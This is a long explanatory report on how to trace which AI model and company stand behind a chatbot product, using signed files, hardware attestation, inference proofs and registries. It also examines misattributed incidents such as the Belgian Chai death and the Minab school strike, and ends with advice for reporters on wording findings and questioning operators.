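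A signature doesn't show that the signer trained the model, since someone could sign a stolen model with their own key. It also becomes invalid once anyone changes a weight, so the contractor's fine-tune needs the contractor's own signature, and even a lower-precision copy of X needs a new one. The hashes of a parent and its fine-tune are no more alike than those of unrelated files, so the link between 5c1e and 88d0 is only a claim in the record. An expert with both files could test that claim by comparing the weights.

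The larger gap is that a signed file doesn't prove which model the live service is running. Penfold could keep a correctly signed copy of wren-chat on a disk and answer Wren's users with another model. Checking signatures would still prevent honest mistakes. If the host of the endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick had loaded Gemma by accident, the check would have caught it.

Outsiders can't check the files of a closed model, but its developer could publish a hash of the weights. If a court later asked for those weights, the developer could show that it had handed over the right file.

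### Attestation by trusted hardware

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai and colleagues present trusted hardware as a promising answer to the limits of outside tests. They trained classifiers to distinguish four models from lower-precision copies of the same models, and accuracy was between 48.7 and 51.65 per cent, no better than guessing. On the smaller models, Model Equality Testing in most tests rejected the lower-precision copy about 5 per cent of the time, the same rate at which it would wrongly reject the original. Token probabilities were better evidence, but four of the 11 services they surveyed in March 2025 didn't provide any.

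A trusted execution environment is a sealed-off part of a processor whose memory even the computer's owner can't normally read or change. The chip holds a private key that its manufacturer can vouch for. Larkfield could use one to check Penfold as follows:

1. Penfold starts its model-serving program inside the sealed area, and the chip records a hash of the program.
2. The program loads wren-chat, calculates the hash of the weights and adds it to the record.
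3. Larkfield sends a new random number, so that Penfold can't reuse an old report.
4. The chip signs a report that contains both hashes, the random number and a public key created inside the sealed area.
5. Larkfield checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It also checks that the program is one it trusts and that the hash of the weights is 5c1e.
6. Larkfield encrypts its messages with the key from the report, so that only the program inside the sealed area can read them.

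If all this works, Larkfield knows which weights the program loaded and that its messages reached that program. Somebody still has to read the program's code, because it could forward messages from the sealed area to another model. The guarantee also ends at Larkfield's server, so a Wren user would benefit only if the app could check the report and connect directly to the sealed area.

Cai and colleagues say the method has a lower performance overhead than cryptographic proofs, but it works only on suitable machines and with the host's cooperation. In 2024, engineers at Phala Network measured the overhead on Nvidia's H100 chips, which are common in data centres. The sealed mode slowed a language model by less than 7 per cent for most typical requests, and by close to zero for large models and long texts.

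Security is a bigger worry than speed. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge attestation reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a hosting company has. Attestation therefore protects well against mistakes and casual cheating, but less well against a host determined to deceive its customers.

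### Proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The host publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. It then sends an answer along with a short mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights.

Producing these proofs takes far more computation than producing the answers. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. In 2025, another system, zkPyTorch, took about 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single processor core. At that speed, proving a five-token reply such as "Ana, of course!" would take more than 12 minutes. Proving systems are improving quickly, but they would need to be thousands of times faster for a companion app to prove every reply as it was sent.

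Proving only a random sample would be more realistic. Suppose that a host uses a cheaper model for one reply in ten and can't predict which replies an auditor will pick. The chance that 44 checks include at least one substitute is

1 − 0.9⁴⁴ = 0.99.

At 15 minutes each, those proofs would take about 11 hours, which is practical for an occasional audit. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which describes an auditing system based on proofs, says that any such system must place little burden on honest providers and keep their models confidential. It also notes that ordinary black-box tests can't detect overbilling for tokens, because it leaves no trace in the answer.

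### Registries, identifiers and maps

A public registry records who is responsible for a model or product. China's lists of filed services are the largest official example, and model-sharing sites serve as unofficial ones. On Hugging Face, the best known of these sites, uploaders can name the base model that a fine-tune came from. *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* (Stalnaker, 2025) examined 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from the site because little was known about how they were related.

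A map like this depends on what uploaders declare, and it can't include Wren unless somebody uploads Wren's weights. The site could check some claims itself, for example by comparing a fine-tune's weights with those of its stated parent. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, it is unclear whether such platforms should be legally responsible for basic integrity checks. The commentary calls on Congress to extend software liability to the distribution of AI models.

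In 2024, Alan Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers for deployed AI systems. Each identifier would refer to one instance of a system, such as a single chat session, and link to information about the system and whom to contact if it causes harm. Wren could display the identifier as a code for a parent to copy into a complaint. The code would let Larkfield find the session and a regulator find Larkfield. It would be most useful for identifying the operator, which behavioural tests can't do. But Larkfield would issue the code and write the information behind it, and a scammer running a fake dating profile wouldn't display one.

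Researchers can also map the supply chain from public statements. Stanford's Ecosystem Graphs project links datasets, models and applications that depend on one another, such as Microsoft's Bing search engine and GPT-4. It can include only relationships that somebody has disclosed or discovered.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they publish. In the first edition, in 2023, no developer disclosed significant information about downstream use, such as how many people used its main model or in which industries. The average score in the December 2025 edition, which covered 13 companies, was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. The use and effects of models after release were still among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The index can identify missing information but can't supply it, and a high score doesn't mean that a company's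 answers were true.

| Proposal | What it records | Who vouches for it | Where the chain can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials | Models, datasets, suppliers and parent models | The company that writes it | A missing parent, or a record nobody updated |
| Signed model file | The exact contents of a file | Whoever holds the private key | Any change to the weights, or a host that loads another file |
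| Hardware attestation | The program and weights on a running server | The chip's manufacturer | Stolen keys, unread code, or an intermediary |
| Proof of inference | That particular weights produced an answer | Nobody, since the customer checks the mathematics | Replies without a proof |
| Public registry | The responsible company and sometimes the model | The applicant, sometimes after an official check | Unlisted products and brand names |
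| System identifier | The operator and a particular session | The operator | Operators who don't display one |
| Map or transparency index | Publicly known links, or how much a company discloses | The researchers, relying on companies' statements | Private relationships |

### The demand for records

In the United States, much of the recent demand for tracing comes from concern about Chinese models. On 20 November, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the results of a seven-month investigation with the Homeland Security Committee. In the foreword (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the two Republican chairmen warn that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin.

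The committees asked three American companies about their models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. The developer who intercepted Cursor's traffic had already made Anysphere's use of Kimi public. DoorDash said it had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, and that replacing one could take six months.

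Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one, so a search for these models in contracts or payments would have found very little. This is a good argument for a separate record. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report attributes 41 per cent of a year's downloads from the leading model-sharing site to Chinese models, but download figures are a poor substitute for such a record. One company may download a file hundreds of times, while another may download it once and use it to serve millions of people.

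*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists an AI bill of materials and a standard for where models come from among the report's 12 recommendations. IANS describes the bill of materials as a way for buyers to identify the models behind a product and trace their origins.

The Trump administration has discussed a simpler rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources. The purpose would be to discourage that use without banning it. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration.

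A rule limited to Chinese models would have to define how much retraining makes a model no longer Chinese. Thomson Reuters, for example, told its own reporters that it uses a "substantially retrained" version of Qwen. Airbnb said its AI activity "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models", which may be true even if a Qwen model handles much of its customer support. It would be simpler to require every company to name its base models, wherever they came from, and let readers judge. H.R. 8094, the bill on links to base models, makes no distinction by country.

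### Objections

Records cost money to write and more to keep accurate, though software can do some of the work. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a commercial product that automatically collects the available details and exports them in either standard format. DoorDash's answers to the committees also suggest that a large company can list its models when asked. Checking the entries costs the most, so it makes sense to require hardware attestation or proofs only where a wrong model could do serious harm, such as in a medical chatbot.

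Companies also object that a full record would expose their training data and system prompts to competitors. A record can have a public part, with the operator and base model, and a private part for regulators and customers. For the private part, the company could publish only hashes. If Larkfield publishes the hash of prompt version 41, it can't later show an investigator a milder prompt and claim it was the one in use. Somebody might guess a short prompt and confirm it by hashing the guess, but Larkfield can prevent that by adding a long random number to the text before hashing.

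False precision is harder to deal with. A sample record from SPDX AI gives a model's energy use as 0.0000036 kilowatt-hours and one test score as 0.4669192. These exact figures don't help establish which model a service runs. Automatic checks can make this worse. *Minimum Elements*, a programmers' proposal based on the German paper, would test whether a record contains the required fields, so a false entry would still pass. Each entry should therefore carry a date and show whether a company declared it, signed it or had hardware attest to it. "Unknown" should be an acceptable answer, as it was in the US government's original 2021 guidance on software records.

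Small developers should have to record only what they chose or changed themselves, and link to their suppliers' records for the rest. They may have no lawyer or compliance staff, and may have built their chatbot on a stranger's fine-tune. If they had to document the whole chain, some would give up and others would guess. A hosting company could generate most of a developer's record, because it already knows which file it loads for each customer. The developer of a hobby app might then have to add only a name, a contact address and the system prompt's version number. If the fine-tune's creator never said which model it was based on, the record would list its parent as "unknown", and a school considering the app could decide whether that was good enough.

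## Incidents blamed on the wrong model or company

After a death or an accident, reporters have to describe the software within hours, usually before anyone has traced the model, and they often use the most famous name. The cases below are documented well enough to show where each error or doubt began and how far the correction spread.

| What went wrong | Case | Early or common account | What the evidence supports |
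|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | A Belgian man's death, 2023 | The chatbot was ChatGPT | It ran on a fine-tune of GPT-J |
| Wrong company | The same death | EleutherAI made the app's chatbots | Chai Research made and ran them |
| Blame for someone else's change | Tessa, an eating-disorder chatbot, 2023 | A chatbot with prewritten answers went wrong | A vendor had added a generative feature |
| Technology assumed | Air Canada's chatbot, 2022 | Generative AI gave a customer bad advice | Nobody has shown how the chatbot worked |
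| Output probably fabricated | A Google search summary, 2024 | Google's AI recommended suicide | Google says the summary never appeared |
| Cause claimed without evidence | A strike on an Iranian school, 2026 | Claude caused the targeting error | Outdated intelligence did, and Claude's part, if any, is unknown |

### The Belgian death and "ChatGPT"

On 28 March 2023, the newspaper La Libre reported that a Belgian father of two had taken his own life after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. A translated extract in the AI Incident Database's *Man Reportedly Committed Suicide Following Conversation with Chai Chatbot* describes Eliza as using "ChatGPT technology". The Brussels Times' *Belgian man dies by suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT* (2023) retold the story in English and attributed the technology to OpenAI.

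The Brussels Times corrected the attribution on 29 March, and its article now says that Eliza used GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI. Journalists at the Belgian newspaper De Standaard tried the app, Chai, and also reported that its chatbots were based on GPT-J, according to a copy of their article in the AI Incident Database.

The best evidence came from the operator, Chai Research. Vice's *He Would Still Be Here* (2023) reports that Chai had fine-tuned GPT-J several times, partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for replies that people prefer. Thomas Rialan, a Chai co-founder, said it "wouldn't be accurate to blame EleutherAI's model", because Chai had made the chatbots "more emotional, fun and engaging". He had no obvious reason to invent this, since it shifted blame towards his own company.

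The exact configuration the man used is less certain. Chai's default chatbot was called Eliza, but users had created others with the same name and different personalities. The journalists tested the app after his death, when Chai was already adding a crisis message, so their tests don't show exactly what he used.

The correction spread unevenly. La Libre named GPT-J in a follow-up interview. But the archived Brussels Times article still has "ChatGPT" in its headline, though its text names GPT-J, and the story's URL on the newspaper's site still contains "chatgpt". OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023), an entry in an automated monitor of AI news, names GPT-J in its summary but refers to a "ChatGPT-based chatbot" two sentences later.

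*Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide* avoided that mistake but wrongly stated that EleutherAI had created the app's bots. EleutherAI had published a model that anyone could download, but it didn't train Eliza's personality or offer Eliza to the public.

### Tessa's unannounced upgrade

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, took its chatbot Tessa offline in 2023 after users reported that it gave them dieting advice. NEDA told Cheddar News that the advice was "off-script" and that its arrangement with the vendor, Cass, left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

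That was an accurate description of the original Tessa. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, said the version they tested could give only prewritten answers. But in an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2023), Cass's founder, Michiel Rauws, said a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI. The researchers had therefore published tests of a different system from the one that gave the advice, although both were called Tessa.

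Rauws said NEDA's contract covered the change. But NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said Cass had made it without the charity's knowledge or approval, according to WYSU (2023), which carried the same story. Both statements could be partly true if the contract allowed upgrades in general terms without mentioning generative AI. Settling this would require the contract and Cass's record of changes. Rauws also identified only a type of technology, not a particular model.

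Futurism argued that NEDA was still responsible because NEDA, not Cass, had offered Tessa to the public. That fairly describes an operator's duty to its users, although Cass might be answerable to NEDA if NEDA had not authorised the change.

Later readers can easily misunderstand what kind of system failed. One article in the AI Incident Database says that Tessa "wasn't created using generative AI techniques", which is true of its creation but misleading about the version that failed. Another article there calls Cass a "generative AI chat assistant". Neither description shows that the system changed between its creation and its failure.

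### Air Canada's unidentified technology

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website after his grandmother died. It wrongly suggested that he could book at the normal price and apply for a bereavement discount later. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation.

Commentators often treat the Air Canada chatbot case as a failure of generative AI. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons used it as an example of "disputes involving generative AI", and Skift's *Air Canada Ordered to Pay for Its Chatbot’s False Info* linked it to the AI behind "the latest chatbot craze". Business Law Today called the program an AI chatbot.

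The law firm McMillan's more careful commentary, *A Word of Caution*, says the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI to write its answers. It might have matched keywords to a script that was wrong or out of date. Another firm, Lenczner Slaght (2024), notes that Air Canada offered no evidence of how its chatbot had been created or trained.

The date makes ChatGPT an unlikely source, since OpenAI released it only on the last day of that November. But businesses could already pay to use earlier language models, so the date doesn't rule out generative AI.

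The tribunal didn't need to resolve this, because Air Canada was responsible for the information on its website whether a person, a script or a model had produced it. Lenczner Slaght points out that the airline could have brought any chatbot supplier into the case as a third party, which might have produced the missing technical evidence. Nobody has proved the common account wrong, so there has been no correction, only a caution in a few legal articles.

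### A screenshot without a source

Google launched AI Overviews, automatic summaries above its search results, in the United States in May 2024. Within days, users shared screenshots of absurd answers, including advice to put glue on pizza. Another screenshot appeared to show Google suggesting that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, and Quartz reported it as a real answer.

On 30 May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that many of the screenshots were fake. She said people had invented dangerous answers on subjects including depression, and that those overviews had never appeared. Quartz still repeated the Golden Gate Bridge story, immediately before citing her post.

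Google had an obvious reason to deny the answer, and only Google had the search logs. But the screenshot proved almost nothing, and neither did the one of America.gov's chatbot answering "I am Qwen". Repeating the search wouldn't have settled the matter either. NBC News' *Glue on pizza?* noted at the time that the answers kept changing and that real and fake ones were hard to tell apart. A reporter could have written that an unverified image was circulating, or left the image out and used the pizza answer instead.

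### Claude and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, an American missile strike on a primary school in the town of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The argument over Claude's role in the strike depended on the same difference between a product and the model inside it, although Claude wasn't a consumer chatbot in this setting.

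The claim that Claude was to blame grew out of separate reports. On 4 March, Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude during the campaign for purposes including "target identification". This was about the campaign in general, not the school. According to AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing*, the local American news site This Week in Worcester reported two days later that an AI program had used old intelligence to flag the school. A reader in the online discussion *AI Error May Have Contributed to Girl's School Bombing in Iran* objected that the story had no named sources.

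By 18 March, OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), a summary labelled as AI-generated, had stated that a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", caused the targeting error.

Better evidence already pointed to a different cause. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported a military investigation's preliminary finding that officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) explained that the school had once been part of a naval base but had been behind its own wall since 2015. However, Futurism pointed to a passage in the Times report saying that investigators were still examining whether any AI model was at fault.

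Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, went further, citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. The compound had probably been on a target list the military had built up over decades. Albergotti described Claude as a tool for scanning and summarising documents inside the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software.

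Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) repeated this correction the next day. A week later, the introduction to Baker's Guardian essay, *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* (2026), said that language models "had nothing to do with the targeting".

Later reporting made that look too confident. In September, Bloomberg described the findings of the Pentagon's unreleased investigation, citing officials familiar with it. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises them as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, rushed targeting and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

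Claude is one component of Maven, a system that combines satellite images, radar, intelligence reports and other data, so a recommendation from Maven did not necessarily come from Claude. The Decoder, relying on earlier reports, wrote that Claude had suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that Claude did not draw up target lists. The source may have wanted to protect Anthropic, and the earlier reports may have attributed the whole system's work to Claude. Maven's logs could show which component suggested the school and whether Claude processed any document about it.

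*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but helped turn it into an operational decision faster and with fewer chances to check it. On this account, AI may have contributed, but the original error is not attributed to a particular model.

Headlines have remained less careful than the text below them. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) names Claude in its title, but its explanation notes uncertainty about how the military used it. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts, but a reader who saw only the headline would think investigators had found a single cause.

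### How the AI Incident Database assigns roles

The AI Incident Database often preserves these accounts long after news coverage ends. It had more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports, when *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) appeared. Under its current rules (Atherton and McGregor, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, 2026), the database records publicly documented allegations without ruling on whether each one is true.

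| Field | Whom or what it covers | Possible entry for Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged developer | Whoever built, trained, supplied or materially produced the technology | X's developer, the contractor, or both |
| Alleged deployer | Whoever selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system | Larkfield |
| Implicated systems | Products, models and types of system | Wren, X, chatbots |

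The developer field combines roles that an investigator needs to separate. In the Belgian record, Chai is the only alleged developer, although EleutherAI trained the base model. The AI Incident Database's *Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System Was Reportedly Implicated in Deadly U.S. Strike* lists both Palantir and Anthropic, although Anthropic supplied only a component. A count of incidents by developer would therefore include the Minab strike in Anthropic's total but leave the Belgian death out of EleutherAI's. Atherton and McGregor warn that such counts don't measure blame or comparative safety.

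The word "alleged" appears on weak and strong attributions alike, so it doesn't help a reader judge the evidence. Chai's founders openly said they had trained Eliza's model, while Claude's part in choosing the school is unresolved, yet both records use the same label. The guide does require more precise wording in titles and descriptions, where editors should write "allegedly" or "reportedly" for claims in a pending lawsuit but state an admission or a court's formal finding directly. If a case settles without an admission, the wrongdoing remains alleged.

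Editors must not guess a developer from a system's style or market share. If they know only the type of company, they can enter a class such as "chatbot developers". Otherwise, they should leave the specific name out. The guide discourages "unknown" tags because readers learn nothing from them. Editors did once use such tags, as in an older AI Incident Database page for "unknown generative AI tools". For an unidentified model, the guide supplies a note stating that nobody has publicly identified the model or developer and giving the source of the claim that AI was involved.

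When new evidence identifies a developer, editors should revise the tags. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they should note the uncertainty and may have to reclassify or remove the incident. Editors rightly keep the original titles and wording of attached news reports as evidence, so "ChatGPT" still appears prominently in the Belgian record. The guide allows a short editor's note, and one sentence would be enough to warn readers about that headline.

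The Minab record has a careful description but misleading labels. The description states only that the military used Maven, "reportedly integrated with" Claude, in the campaign's targeting. One of the two reports attached to the record in August 2026 was Baker's essay denying that language models had any role in the targeting. But the record lists Claude as an alleged implicated system, and an automatic classification gives "AI" as the entity presented as the main cause.

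MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which analyses the same incidents, adds ratings for information quality and confidence in the classification. A similar rating beside each developer, deployer and model would be more useful than the word "alleged". The Minab record could then show high confidence that the US military was the deployer and low confidence that Claude was a cause.

Naming a company also doesn't ensure that anyone will act. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 962 incidents in the database and found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily increase accountability. Whether anyone responded depended heavily on context, including who built the technology and whom it harmed. Naming the wrong company can make this worse by directing complaints to one that has no control over the product.

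### Wording a finding

A published sentence should claim no more than the evidence supports and should include the test date. These examples use Wren and a suspected base model, X.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| A reply in which the chatbot names its model | "In a conversation on 3 December, Wren's reply named X as its model. We could not confirm this." |
| A screenshot from someone else | "An image posted online appears to show Wren naming X. We could not verify the image." |
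| A match in one behavioural test | "In our test on 3 December, Wren's answers resembled X's more than those of 26 other models." |
| Matching answers and token counts | "Two kinds of test suggest that Wren uses X or a closely related model." |
| An identifier in network traffic | "On 3 December, Wren's app sent requests labelled with X's name." |
| A statement from the operator | "Larkfield says that Wren uses X." |
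| Matching statements from the operator and the supplier | "Larkfield and X's developer both say that Wren uses X." |
| Training records or a comparison of weights | "Wren's model is a fine-tune of X, according to the contractor's training records." |
| Logs of the reply, checked against the host's records | "Server logs show that a fine-tune of X wrote the reply of 14 November." |
| No reliable evidence of the model | "Larkfield runs Wren. We could not establish which model it uses." |

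A claim about what caused a harmful reply needs its own evidence. Even if Wren is proven to run on a fine-tune of X, the contractor's training, the system prompt or a missing filter might have caused the reply, rather than X's original training. If the transcript and records support it, the accurate wording is "Wren, which runs on a fine-tune of X, encouraged the user", not "X encouraged the user".

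A headline about an incident should normally name the product or its operator, since those are usually easier to establish. It should name the exact model only when the model's identity is well established and important. The identity was well established in Adam Raine's case because he used ChatGPT, which OpenAI develops and operates, and PolitiFact could name GPT-4o as the model. Researchers who bought access from an unofficial reseller should likewise report results for "an endpoint sold as GPT-5", not for GPT-5.

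### What to save before contacting the company

An operator may change a chatbot as soon as a reporter asks about it, so the evidence has to be complete before the first email. For each conversation, the tester should save:

- the date and time, with the time zone, and the country from which the tester connected;
- the account, its age setting and subscription, and any stored memories or custom instructions;
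- the app's version, the device and every visible setting, including the selected character or model;
- the full transcript from the first message, including failed attempts and regenerated replies;
- a continuous screen recording that begins before the conversation is open;
- the network requests and responses, if the tester can lawfully capture them, with passwords and access tokens removed from any copy that leaves the newsroom;
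- dated copies of the store listing, terms, privacy policy and any page that names a model.

The selected character would have mattered in the Chai case because several chatbots were called Eliza. The tester should keep the original files, calculate a hash for each one and work only on copies. If a user supplied the conversation, a reporter should ask to see it in the user's account or an official data export, since a forwarded image can't be checked the same way.

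Asking another chatbot whether an image is real is not a reliable way to check. The AI Incident Database lists a March 2026 case in which Gemini and Grok reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of a graveyard connected with the Minab strike as showing an unrelated disaster.

### Questions for the operator and the developer

The reporter should send each company the exact sentence to be published about it, with enough evidence to check the claim. The reporter should remove the user's name and account details unless the user has agreed to share them. The questions need to be specific because a general request for comment is likely to get a general denial.

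For the operator:

1. Is the attached transcript accurate and complete? If not, what do your records show?
2. Which model wrote these replies, and did any other model write or edit part of them?
3. Who fine-tuned that model, and who wrote the system prompt?
4. Did you or a supplier change the model, prompt or filters in the month before this conversation, or after it?
5. Which company hosts the model, and did you reach it through a reseller or router?
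6. If you won't name the model, is our statement that it is X wrong?

For the developer of the suspected model:

1. Did this operator have an account with you on the date of the conversation?
2. Could it have used your model through a cloud company, a contractor or a reseller, and have you checked?
3. Do your records show these requests, or have you no way to search for them?
4. If your model's weights are public, do you have any evidence that this product uses them?
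5. Which parts of the sentence we plan to publish do you dispute, and on what evidence?

If another company built or maintains the chatbot, as Cass did for NEDA, the reporter should ask that company the same questions as the operator. The reporter should also ask them separately whether the operator approved each change, because their accounts may differ.

A company that says "They are not our customer" may be ruling out only a direct account, as with Alilo's talking bunny. The developer of an open model may know nothing about a product built on it. A refusal to comment confirms nothing, and anyone publishing an article should state which company declined to answer which question.

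A few working days is reasonable for a company that has to search its logs. If the chatbot is still giving dangerous replies, the reporter should tell the operator immediately and may need to publish sooner. In that case, the article can name the product and its operator and leave out the model until there is evidence of which one was used.

If the attribution is wrong, the publisher should correct the headline, social media preview and text, and add a dated note stating the original error. It should redirect the old web address if that contains the wrong name. It should also write to the outlets and incident databases that repeated the claim, because some, like the OECD's monitor, collect their entries automatically and may never revisit the article.
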